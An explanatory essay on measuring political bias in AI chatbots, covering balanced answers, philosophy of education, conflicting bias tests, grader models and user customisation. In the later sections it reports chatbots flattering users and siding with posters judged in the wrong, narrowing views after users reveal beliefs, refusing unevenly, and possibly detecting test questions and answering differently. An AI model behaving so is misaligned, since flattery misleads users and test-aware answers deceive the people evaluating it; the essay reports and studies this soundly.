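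This looks much less encouraging than the approval study, partly because of the pass mark of 4 out of 5, which is equivalent to 0.75 on the scale that Stray and colleagues used. Their balanced answers scored 0.68 and 0.69 and would have fallen short, although the two studies asked people somewhat different questions. Opponents may find an answer tolerable without feeling that it properly represents them.

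Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report that models covering more views had tended to look more politically slanted in an earlier study. They suggest that a bland, centrist answer can seem neutral because it leaves most views out. That is plausible, but the comparison covered only seven models and 15 questions. With so few models, a correlation as strong as theirs (−0.41) would arise by chance about a third of the time.

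Counting views creates a problem of its own, because adding a view never lowers the score. Stray and colleagues point out that in practice an extra view can make an answer tedious to read or annoy people who hold the others. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting a second number, validity, alongside coverage:

validity = number of views in the answer that people actually support / number of views in the answer

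An answer on gun control that included all six views and four more that nobody holds would have perfect coverage but a validity of only 0.6.

A model may also narrow its answer to suit the person asking. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models represented fewer views after the user revealed a belief. A test that uses only anonymous questions could therefore overestimate the range of views given to people who, like Adam Johnson, mention their politics first.

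### Approval and accuracy

Both measures depend on what readers think of an answer, and readers can approve of a false one. Republicans and Democrats might have approved equally of the outdated deadline that most models gave Arizona voters.

Stray and colleagues still expect the search for equal approval to encourage accuracy, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. They cite evidence that political motives help when members of the public check facts together. But such objections protect only against errors that one side has a reason to expose. Seeking equal approval could even discourage accuracy, because leaving out a true statement that embarrasses one side may raise that side's approval and bring the two scores closer together. The researchers say future work will have to test whether approval leads to accurate answers.

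The study reduced the difficulty by using questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Real questions often mix the two. Someone who asks about a carbon tax may want to know whether emissions warm the planet, how much a tax would reduce them, and how much people today should pay to protect people in the future. A good answer could answer the first question plainly, explain what economists are unsure about on the second, and present both sides only on the third. The study's balanced answers gave each side one short paragraph, which left little room for such distinctions.

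A chatbot also has to decide which views to include, and Stray and colleagues suggest basing this on how many people hold them. If an answer has room for four views, any like-minded group making up a quarter of the population would be entitled to one. They argue that leaving out a large group is dangerous because people shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy, but they would allow exceptions, such as for incitement to violence. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* uses a looser test, which Poole-Dayan's team adopted. It counts an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. These two criteria conflict whenever a quarter of the population believes something that the evidence has refuted.

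### Which questions deserve a balanced answer

Philosophers of education have argued about the same problem in schools, where teachers have to decide which questions to present as open. In 2008 the philosopher Michael Hand defended the epistemic criterion, which makes the decision depend on the evidence and arguments, regardless of how many people disagree. Under this criterion, teachers should try to persuade pupils of the answer if the evidence and arguments settle the question, and otherwise explain the arguments and let pupils make up their own minds.

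In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, Hand divides moral rules into three groups. Some are justified, such as the rules against cheating and breaking promises, because there are decisive reasons to follow them. Others are controversial, such as a rule against eating meat, because the arguments are inconclusive. The rest are unjustified, and his examples include the prohibition of homosexual acts. He writes that presenting a justified or unjustified rule as a matter of reasonable disagreement is "tantamount to deception".

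Hand's criterion would treat many of the 20 issues in the approval study as controversial, but it would sometimes go against public opinion. In a country where half the population condemned homosexuality, a chatbot following the criterion would not give that view equal standing, while one aiming for maximum equal approval probably would. Not all the human rights statements in Fisher and colleagues' test would deserve direct answers under the criterion, since the reasons against torture look decisive but the reasons for a right to paid holidays may not be.

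Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, criticises two arguments Hand gives for the criterion. Hand argues that teachers should teach settled matters as settled because pupils who see a teacher stay neutral despite compelling evidence will learn to care about consensus instead of evidence. Tillson agrees with two other critics, Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith, that this needn't happen, because pupils may conclude that the teacher wants them to work out the answer. Hand also argues that a teacher can persuade pupils of an unsettled claim only by bypassing their reason, which is indoctrination. Tillson replies that evidence can make a belief reasonable without making it unreasonable to disagree.

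Tillson still defends the criterion where being wrong would do serious harm. In one example, a heavy smoker learns that he has lung cancer, probably caused by smoking. When he complains that nobody told him of the danger, his doctor replies that he never asked. Tillson argues that people who know something so important have a duty to volunteer it, so a teacher must not leave pupils to form their own opinion about whether smoking causes cancer. A chatbot that met this standard would correct a dangerous mistake even if the user had asked only for arguments on both sides.

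Hand uses the teacher's intentions to distinguish teaching that aims to persuade from teaching that doesn't. Tillson objects that two teachers could behave identically and differ only in their intentions. He thinks what they do matters too, including small things such as nodding at one pupil's opinion and raising an eyebrow at another's. Looking at conduct suits chatbots because a tester can examine an answer's wording without deciding whether a machine has intentions. One participant in the approval study complained that Claude's answer on birthright citizenship called the opposing view "deeply difficult to defend". By Hand's criterion, that phrase is acceptable only if the arguments are decisive.

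Several critics doubt that teachers can reliably judge whether a moral question is settled. In *The Epistemic Criterion*, Cooling (2014) accuses Hand of being over-confident that reason can decide such questions. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* accepts that teachers can pass on moral beliefs without indoctrination, but warns that they may mistake a controversial rule for an uncontroversial one. If an AI developer made the same mistake, it would reach far more people.

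In *The Poverty of Contractarian Moral Education*, Clayton and Stevens question whether Hand's moral theory passes his own test. He holds that basic moral rules are justified because people need them to avoid conflict and to cooperate. Many leading moral philosophers, including Rawls and Derek Parfit, reject theories of this kind. Clayton and Stevens recognise that this disagreement doesn't refute Hand, since even sensible people make mistakes and his test is whether the evidence supports only one conclusion. But they don't think he has shown that the evidence does so. A chatbot could avoid some of this difficulty by treating the rule against cheating as settled and the explanation for it as open, because philosophers who disagree about why cheating is wrong still agree that it is.

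Clayton and Stevens prefer Rawls's approach to schooling. Rawls wanted citizens with different religions and philosophies to be able to accept the principles behind their shared institutions, so those principles shouldn't rest on a disputed doctrine, even a true one. This approach would support balance on some questions that have a correct answer. Tillson (2023) argues in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* that such theories either have absurd consequences or must undermine themselves to avoid them. It is also unclear how far a rule for public schools applies to a private company's chatbot, which people can stop using whenever they like.

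Warnick and Smith propose "soft-directive" teaching as an alternative to a strict choice between neutrality and persuasion. The teacher says which position seems most reasonable and why, then encourages pupils to look for mistakes in the reasoning. This would suit questions where the evidence favours one answer without settling it. Tillson worries that such sustained advocacy can still push pupils towards a belief when other beliefs are reasonable. The worry is greater with a persuasive chatbot, because users may remember the answer it favoured but forget the caveats.

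### Moral truth and false balance

What counts as a balanced answer to a moral question also depends on whether moral questions have correct answers. Moral realists hold that they do, and that the answers don't depend on what anyone thinks. For a realist, the wrongness of slavery is a fact, and giving its defenders equal standing would be as misleading as giving it to people who think the Earth is flat. A survey of American voters in 1850 would have found large camps on both sides of slavery, but it would have left out the people who were enslaved, and an answer that both camps approved of equally would still have been wrong.

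Realists can nonetheless favour balance on many questions. They may think that abortion is either permissible or not, but admit that they, or a chatbot's developer, don't know which. A balanced answer then reflects uncertainty about a fact, as when a doctor describes two possible diagnoses. A realist will want the answer to change as the arguments improve, regardless of public opinion.

Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of what people think or feel. Some hold that "slavery is wrong" expresses an attitude instead of describing a fact. If so, an answer that accurately describes both sides' attitudes to abortion misses no moral fact, and maximum equal approval may seem a sensible way for people with conflicting attitudes to live together. Others think moral claims are true only relative to a society's standards, so a chatbot might need to give different answers in different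 countries. Still others believe that all moral claims are false, and could accept a balanced answer only as a report of what people believe.

None of these theories implies that a chatbot should be balanced about slavery. An anti-realist can oppose slavery as fiercely as anyone and want chatbots to condemn it. Many anti-realists also think that some moral attitudes are better supported than others, because they are more consistent, better informed or more impartial. Hand's argument that people need rules to live together is based on human needs and doesn't require independent moral facts. A developer therefore doesn't have to settle whether moral realism is true before deciding that some moral questions are closed. Realists and anti-realists would give different reasons for a balanced answer, but they could often agree on when to give one.

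An answer gives false balance when it makes a question seem more open than the evidence and arguments leave it. A paragraph on each side of whether smoking causes cancer would do this even if every sentence were accurate, because readers would take equal space to mean equal support. A survey of approval can fail to detect the problem, since people who believe the weaker case will be pleased to see it included. In the approval study, only 4% of the ratings of balanced answers showed strong dislike, and 10% of the people who gave those ratings complained of false balance. The opposite error is to present an open question as settled, and a chatbot that always avoids one of these errors will often make the other.

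Abortion is so difficult partly because many people on both sides consider the question closed. People who believe that abortion kills a child think a balanced answer treats killing as a matter of opinion, while people who believe that banning it violates women's basic rights think the same answer treats those rights as negotiable. By Hand's criterion, only decisive arguments can close the question, however certain either side is. A balanced answer could still explain that each side sees a fundamental wrong at stake, instead of describing abortion as a trade-off between competing preferences. Some participants in the approval study complained that treating moral issues as trade-offs of this kind was dehumanising.

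## Why tests of the same chatbots disagree about their bias

Several teams have tested whether leading chatbots favour one side of politics, and their results seem to conflict. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89% for even-handedness. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimated that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. But Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported for the Washington Post that a newer OpenAI model answered nearly every question with left-leaning arguments alone. The tests covered different model versions, but they also used different questions, graders and rules for what counts as a pass, and these differences greatly affect the results.

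### Opposing requests

In Anthropic's method, called Paired Prompts, testers send a model two requests on the same topic from opposite political sides and compare the answers. In one pair, one request takes the Democrats' side on healthcare policy and the other the Republicans'. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score badly, even if every sentence were true.

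The November 2025 test had 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as persuasive essays, evaluations of evidence and funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. On the main measure, even-handedness, a pair passed if both answers were helpful and similar in depth and strength of evidence. Anthropic also counted how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often the model refused.

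Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, followed by xAI's Grok 4 at 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 66%. Models acknowledged opposing views much less often. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers, while Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 did so in 31% to 35%. Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate, at 9%.

Anthropic admits it couldn't make the conditions identical. Claude ran with a system prompt that tells it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, and Anthropic has found that such instructions can noticeably affect the results. This difference might explain part of why GPT-5 scored lower, though Gemini scored highest without such a prompt.

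Anthropic also chose how strict the test would be. It notes that models would rarely pass if words like "although" had to appear in the same place in both answers, and that comparing only length would miss slanted wording. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When most leading models score this close to the maximum, testers can still use Paired Prompts to catch a bad one, as they did with Llama 4, but they learn little about which of the others is fairest.

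### Loaded questions

OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT stays objective when users ask politically slanted questions. Its staff wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The strongly conservative version includes the claim that the country "is being invaded", and the strongly liberal one the phrase "racist border militarization".

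A version of GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when the user hadn't asked for that, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores for OpenAI's older models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models were less objective when answering strongly liberal questions than strongly conservative ones.

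It is hard to say what a score of 0.1 means to a user. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero. The 30% improvement shows the newer models follow OpenAI's rules better, but not whether a conservative and a liberal would both notice the difference.

The estimate of fewer than 1 biased answer in 10,000 comes from applying the same grading to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic. It covers all answers, including recipes and computer code. If 1 answer in 100 concerned politics, up to 1% of the political answers could be biased and the estimate would still hold. If only 1 in 1,000 did, up to 10% could be. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions. OpenAI also excluded answers that draw on web search, where the choice of sources can add a slant.

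Stray and colleagues, who also cite a 2026 OpenAI evaluation, criticise the companies' tests for opaque methods and for not asking people what they think of the answers. The complaint about opacity fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. OpenAI published some example questions and a simplified version of the grader's instructions, while Anthropic released its questions and full grading instructions for anyone to reuse.

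### What readers notice

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured bias by asking more than 10,000 Americans whether answers from 24 models favoured the Democrats or the Republicans. Across more than 180,000 judgements, participants saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed. The Democrats' agreement is significant because the hostile media effect, the tendency to see coverage as biased against one's own side, would lead them to report a slant to the right.

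Stanford Graduate School of Business describes one answer that readers saw as left-leaning. The answer argued that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness", but it did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. When the researchers told models to be neutral, readers found the answers less biased and better. A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that American states remain divided.

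Readers can miss a slant when an answer leaves out something they didn't know, and they may see bias in an accurate answer they dislike. An answer can also seem unslanted and still be poor. In the approval study by Stray and colleagues, GPT-5.4's default responses had the largest liberal lean, with average approval of 0.72 among liberals and 0.60 among conservatives. Grok 4.1 had almost no lean, at 0.61 and 0.60, but conservatives liked its answers no more than GPT's, and liberals liked them much less. On 19 of the 20 issues, another kind of answer would have pleased one side more than Grok's did without pleasing the other less. That was true of GPT's answers on only five issues.

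Grok's average also hides slants in both directions. Its answers did better with liberals on abortion and universal basic income, and better with conservatives on deportation and taxing the wealthy. A user who asks about only one of these issues gets a slanted answer regardless of the average.

### Thirty words or fewer

For its June 2026 test, the Washington Post put questions that Westwood and his co-authors had developed to six models and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on conservative principles,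 gave only left-leaning arguments in half its answers. The Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 had the highest share of left-only answers.

These percentages come from about 30 questions per model, so Claude and Grok differ by a single question. The Post's instructions had a larger effect. They told the models to answer in no more than 30 words, at the reading level of a 14-year-old. Few users ask for that, and 30 words leave little room to present a second side.

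*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat the test with fewer restrictions. Without the word limit, GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell from about 80% to 62%. It fell to 34% when the author also removed the Post's other instructions. One of those was not to give "the essay" a title, and the author suspects that the word "essay" led the model to argue for one side.

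The author then removed questions whose supposed right-wing answer had little support among Republicans, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.5 gave both sides 81.1% of the time and only left-leaning arguments 15.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 always gave both sides.

Much of the slant reappeared when two newer models rescored the answers more strictly, checking for any preference between the sides. They found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's. An answer can include both sides and still recommend one, so GPT-5.5 fails almost a fifth of the time if it has to mention both sides, and almost three-quarters of the time if it must not prefer either.

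The three tests that compared rival developers agree better on the order of the models than on the size of the problem:

| Developer | Opposing requests treated evenly (Anthropic) | Liberal approval minus conservative approval (Stray and colleagues) | Only left-leaning arguments (Schaul) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 89% | 0.12 | 80% |
| Anthropic | 94–95% | 0.06 | 43% |
| Google | 97% | 0.07 | 7% |
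| xAI | 96% | 0.01 | 40% |
| Meta | 66% | 0.10 | Not tested |

Each column covers a different version of most of the models, and the developers have released newer ones since. Still, OpenAI's model did worse than Anthropic's, Google's and xAI's in every column. Together with the ratings that Westwood and his co-authors collected, these results are good evidence that the default responses of most leading models leaned left by American standards in 2025 and early 2026, though how far they leaned depends on the test.

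### Equal treatment and balance

A model can treat opposing requests equally and still favour one side when nobody has asked it to. If a user requests an essay for the death penalty, then one against it, and gets two equally good essays, the model passes Paired Prompts. But the same model might argue for abolition every time it is asked whether the death penalty is right. Claude's high scores from Anthropic and its 43% in the Post's test are therefore compatible.

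Users need both properties. A student writing a speech needs a chatbot that will argue an assigned side well, while Adam Johnson, who was comparing Senate candidates in West Virginia, needed one whose default response was fair to both.

Anthropic's percentages also don't show which side benefited when a pair failed. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, a 2026 paper on bias that readers can easily miss, has a grader score each pair from 0 to 2 and name the side it favours. The grader also looks at which information an answer includes or leaves out.

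Any paired test depends on the two requests being counterparts, and deciding whether they are is a political judgement. OpenAI classed "What are the biggest costs of an open US border with Mexico?" as only mildly conservative, but many liberals would deny that the border is open. A model that corrected this premise but accepted the premise of the liberal counterpart might be treating the two requests unequally, or it might be answering both accurately.

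### Refusals

Testers also disagree about how to score a refusal to answer. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that most chatbots' safeguards against taking political positions were easy to get around. It named Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as exceptions because they repeatedly refused to answer two political quizzes. OpenAI would count an unjustified refusal as bias, while Anthropic reports refusals separately. In the multilingual study *Clash of Languages*, which adapted Anthropic's method, a model counts as even-handed on a pair of requests if it declines both.

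A chatbot that refused every political question would therefore score very well on some tests and very badly on others. Refusals can also be uneven. In *Clash of Languages*, models refused to argue against a position almost three times as often as they refused to argue for one, though three of the eleven models accounted for most of the difference.

Vague answers also lead graders to disagree. Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade answers that Claude had graded, using a sample of 250 prompts, and the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to an appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one said only that the issue was complicated and people had different views. Claude failed such pairs because the vague answer didn't do what the user had asked.

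### Models that grade models

Developers use models to grade answers because people can't read many thousands of them quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Anthropic concludes that the models were more consistent than people.

High agreement between graders is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of pairs at random. They will both pass a pair 81% of the time and both fail it 1% of the time, so they will agree on 82% of pairs without reading any of them. Graders that agree consistently can also share a mistake. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models' apparent neutrality is relative to a baseline that has itself shifted. If graders learned from much the same text as the models they grade, both may treat a left-of-centre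 answer as central.

*Clash of Languages* shows how much the choice of grader can matter. Three models from different developers graded the same pairs, and the share they passed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. The strictest grader failed about five times as many pairs as the most lenient. The 11-point gap between their pass rates is much wider than the 3 points separating the top four models in Anthropic's 2025 test. The graders agreed that the worst topics were gender, immigration and climate change, so their rankings of topics deserve more confidence than any single percentage.

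Human graders have political opinions too, but researchers can ask about those and report each side's ratings separately. Asking a model about its politics is not yet enough to classify its ratings the same way.

### Wording, task and language

Researchers often build test questions from templates, which let them insert many topics into the same sentence. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared such questions with ones a model wrote to imitate real users. The two sets covered the same six topics and were meant to express the same attitudes. Three other models judged the answers, and Chalkidis converted their judgements to a scale from −2 to +2, with 0 as neutral.

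Results from the templated and more natural questions differed most on climate change. When a supposedly neutral user sought information, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored −1.63 on the templated questions, close to fully endorsing urgent action, and −0.39 on the more natural ones. The templates used the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", and the model apparently responded as if the user had claimed the problem was severe. Across all 18 combinations of topic and task with a neutral user, answers to templated questions were on average 0.48 points from neutral, compared with 0.07 for the more natural questions.

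Models may also detect that templated questions are tests. Human judges found these questions less realistic than real ones, and models acting as judges distinguished the two more sharply than the humans did. A model that detects a test might answer more cautiously than it would for a user, though Chalkidis didn't show that this happened. The study also didn't establish which set of questions correctly shows how the model leans with real users, because the available chat logs contained too few suitable questions to measure that.

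Results also depend on the task the chatbots are given. Researchers from Aarhus and Copenhagen asked models to take positions on statements from Danish election questionnaires. The University of Copenhagen (2026) announced the results under a headline calling chatbots biased and unfit for political advice. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) instead gave six models writing tasks before Sweden's September election. They combined 107 policy proposals, such as a tax on flying, with 77 kinds of request and three ways of framing them, and collected 148,302 answers.

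The researchers found no clear preference for any party. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but after correcting for the number of comparisons, the differences between parties were too small to rule out chance. ChatGPT gave neutral or ambivalent text more often than the others did, although OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the Post's test. A model that has to agree or disagree with a statement can show a lean that it doesn't show in an essay. The Swedish requests also came from the kind of template that Chalkidis criticises, and many writing tasks mostly measure whether a model follows instructions.

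*Clash of Languages* measured the effect of wording and language together. The researchers had 11 models write passages for, against and neutrally about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each model, language and topic, they trained a program on the passages for and against, then used it to place the neutral passages between the two. If a model's neutral passages about immigration were closer to its passages for immigration in Thai than in English, its neutral point differed between the two languages.

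Language, topic and model together explained only 12% of the total variation. Within that explained portion, language accounted for 62% and the choice of model for 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a developer can't fix the problem with one correction per language. The other 88% of the total variation came from differences among the ten prompts for each combination, and it remained when the researchers turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words. Rewording a request can therefore change an answer more than switching to another company's chatbot.

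There are two reasons for caution about the language result. The researchers translated each phrase only once, so a different translation might also have shifted the answers. Human readers agreed only weakly with the program about individual passages, but much more closely about averages for whole topics.

### Preference and evidence

All these tests can count accuracy as bias. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* notes that models that focus on factual accuracy can look politically slanted when the facts favour one side. If a chatbot rejects false claims about vaccines, and one party's voters believe those claims more often, its answers will look tilted against that party.

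David Rozado, a computer scientist who has published widely on political bias in AI, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting, propose measuring two things separately. Their plan appears in Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*. Viewpoint preference (VP) is how far a model favours some views, institutions or people over others. Epistemic integrity (EI) is how well it handles evidence, which includes recalling facts, making accurate forecasts, describing opposing views fairly and applying the same standards to both sides. They combine the two in a formula:

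ideological bias = VP × (1 − EI)

Suppose preference and integrity both run from 0 to 1, and a model has a strong preference of 0.6. Its bias is 0.06 if its integrity is 0.9, but 0.48 if its integrity is 0.2. A model that handled evidence perfectly, with an integrity of 1, would have no bias, however much it favoured one side.

That is reasonable for a question such as whether a tariff raised prices, but not for one such as whether abortion should be legal, because people who agree on every relevant fact can still disagree about it. A chatbot with perfect integrity could always argue for one side and still get a bias score of zero. Because the formula combines so many skills into one score, excellent forecasts could also offset unfairness to opposing arguments.

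Their experiments avoid some of these difficulties. In what they call turnabout tests, a model evaluates the same kind of evidence twice with only the political cues changed. For example, it might grade a mathematical proof by someone on the left, then the same proof by someone on the right. The researchers don't need to locate the political centre, because the quality of a proof doesn't depend on its author's politics.

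In a 2026 update, Rozado tested thirty models. When only a person's politics changed, the models leaned slightly to the left on average, and more capable models leaned less. The lean was larger when the evidence itself was political, such as data on whether a policy had worked, and more capable models were not clearly better in those cases. Telling models to ignore irrelevant political cues reduced the lean but didn't remove it.

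The second result is harder to interpret, because a model that doubts a surprising finding more than a familiar one isn't necessarily biased. A careful reader should also be more suspicious of a study that contradicts a hundred earlier ones. To show bias, the paired findings would have to be equally plausible before anyone had seen the new evidence. Rozado also plans to give people the same tasks. Until he does, the results show that models are inconsistent, but not whether they are worse than the experts or journalists a user might otherwise consult.

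### What a common test would need

Researchers are not close to agreeing on a single score for political bias. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that political bias cannot be well defined because political neutrality is not well defined, and Anthropic says that nobody agrees on how to define or measure it. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), Rozado tried to compensate for the weaknesses of individual methods by combining four of them into an index. One measured how closely models' language resembled that of Republican and Democratic legislators. An index is less sensitive to a flaw in one method, but it can hide the difference between a model that argues one side badly on request and one that volunteers its opinions.

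Researchers are closer to agreeing on parts of a test, and they have begun to reuse one another's work. The Post borrowed questions from Westwood and his co-authors, *Clash of Languages* adapted Anthropic's grading method, and Stray and colleagues released their questions, answers and ratings. A common test could report separate results for opposing requests, default responses, factual accuracy and refusals, which would make it harder for a developer to advertise a good score on one as proof of general neutrality.

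*Polistemics* (2026), a method for testing how models present political parties' positions, suggests how people who disagree about neutrality could share a test. Graders answer only yes-or-no questions about what a text does, such as whether it praises the party's position, adds charged language, or presents the party's views as facts. A separate set of rules turns the answers into scores. Two organisations could accept the same answers but score them differently if one thought that softening a party's harsh language was polite and the other thought it misled voters. *Polistemics* also penalises both unjustified certainty and unjustified doubt, so a model can't earn a perfect score by hedging everything.

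The test would have to be large. In *Clash of Languages*, ten prompts showed the overall pattern reliably but gave a poor estimate for any one model on one topic in one language. The reliability of that estimate was about 0.4, where 1 is perfect. By a standard formula for lengthening tests, raising it to 0.9 would take about 140 prompts. Covering 14 topics in 16 languages would then require roughly 30,000 answers from each model, and the test would have to be repeated after each major update.

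Software can grade that many, but people of different political views need to check its grades in every language. Stray and colleagues needed more than 7,000 people to rate answers in one country. A practical test would probably have people rate a few hundred answers and use software for the rest only where its grades matched both liberals' and conservatives' ratings, because a grader that matched only one side's would itself be biased.

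## Leaving the decision to users and the public

A good test can measure how biased a chatbot is, but someone still has to decide how much bias to accept, and one proposal is to leave that to each user. People who dislike a chatbot's slant can change its settings or try another chatbot, so nobody has to settle what counts as neutral for everyone else.

### The case for individual choice

In an interview in early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "no two people are ever going to agree" that a single model is unbiased on every topic. He said the answer was to give users more detailed control. New Atlas' *Mightier than the sword* reproduces parts of the interview.

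Users know how they plan to use an answer. The Democratic voter in Los Angeles who asked Claude for progressive sources wanted a slanted selection, so a rule requiring balance in every answer would have made Claude less useful to them.

People also disagree about values, which testing cannot resolve. Balanced answers lowered approval only slightly on most issues, but on abortion many conservatives liked them much less than answers on their own side. If users decide for themselves, those conservatives can get a different kind of answer without imposing it on anyone. A bad choice mainly affects the person who makes it, while a flawed common standard affects every user at once.

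Competition puts some pressure on companies, since one that annoys its customers may lose them. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three American campaign groups, also stress that users play an active part by writing instructions, supplying their own source material, judging the reply and asking again. The groups quote a Supreme Court ruling that leaves judgments about balance "to speakers and their audiences".

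Altman noticed that people are often more willing to restrict what others see than what they see themselves. In arguments about Facebook, he said, everyone was confident that nothing in their own feed would radicalise them, but worried about other people's feeds. Much of that worry is misplaced if people are right about themselves, but if they are overconfident, individual choice protects them less than they think.

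### What users can change

In February 2023, OpenAI promised to let users customise ChatGPT up to "limits defined by society", as quoted in Boucher's *Response to OpenAI's How AI Systems Should Behave* (2023). A year later, Altman still described this as a future development, telling Axios that AI products would need "quite a lot of individual customization", according to AllSides' *Altman says ChatGPT will have to evolve in “uncomfortable” ways* (2024).

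ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now accept standing instructions, such as a request to hear the best opposing argument before any recommendation, and can use details from earlier conversations. ChatGPT also has preset personalities that change its tone. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes the company's approach as objectivity by default, with strong user controls.

When Westwood and his co-authors told models to be neutral, readers found the answers less biased. But an instruction doesn't change what a model learned in training, and switching to another product may help less than advertised. Even Gab's conservative chatbot, Arya, often gave only left-leaning arguments in the Washington Post's test.

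Many people also don't tell AI systems how to respond to them. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), a study of 9,830 conversations with Claude, found that users said how they wanted Claude to interact with them in only 30% of conversations. The sample excluded very brief exchanges and probably contained many early adopters, so the share among all users may be lower. Most people will therefore get something close to the default response, which someone other than the user has to choose.

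Individual choice also works better for qualities that users can judge for themselves. Someone who cooks from a chatbot's recipe soon learns whether it was good. But a voter who gets the wrong deadline may find out only after the election, and a reader may never learn that an answer left out a strong argument. Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it, as with many car repairs. Competition does little to improve such goods unless buyers have help judging them.

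### Flattery and trust

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. If users mistake agreement for good judgement, letting them choose between chatbots will reward the sycophantic ones.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how common sycophancy was in 11 models, which newer ones have since replaced. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

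In one of the team's experiments, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. Afterwards, those who got approval were about 25% more convinced they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

Participants also trusted the approving chatbot more. Across this experiment and a similar one with imagined conflicts, they rated it 6% to 8% higher for capability and reliability and 6% to 9% higher for moral qualities such as integrity. They were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. They often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest", although it was only repeating their own view.

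In another experiment, the researchers showed people the same replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI system had. People trusted the replies less when they believed an AI system had written them, but approving replies made them just as sure that they were in the right.

The experiments compared a chatbot that approved with one that disapproved, but did not include a neutral one. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from people's dislike of being criticised. The researchers say a neutral condition was hard to create because people often took neutral replies as approval.

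*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares an ordinary chatbot with an objective one and two flattering ones. People rated the objective version less respectful than the other three. Its average score was 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the most flattering. The ordinary version did about as well as the flattering ones. So a company may gain little from extra flattery, but removing the agreeableness users are used to could make its chatbot less popular.

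Some people choose flattery knowingly. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. They picked the flattering one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

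A chatbot's popularity is poor evidence of its reliability, because people may choose it for its pleasant company. A defender of individual choice can fairly say that this preference isn't an error.

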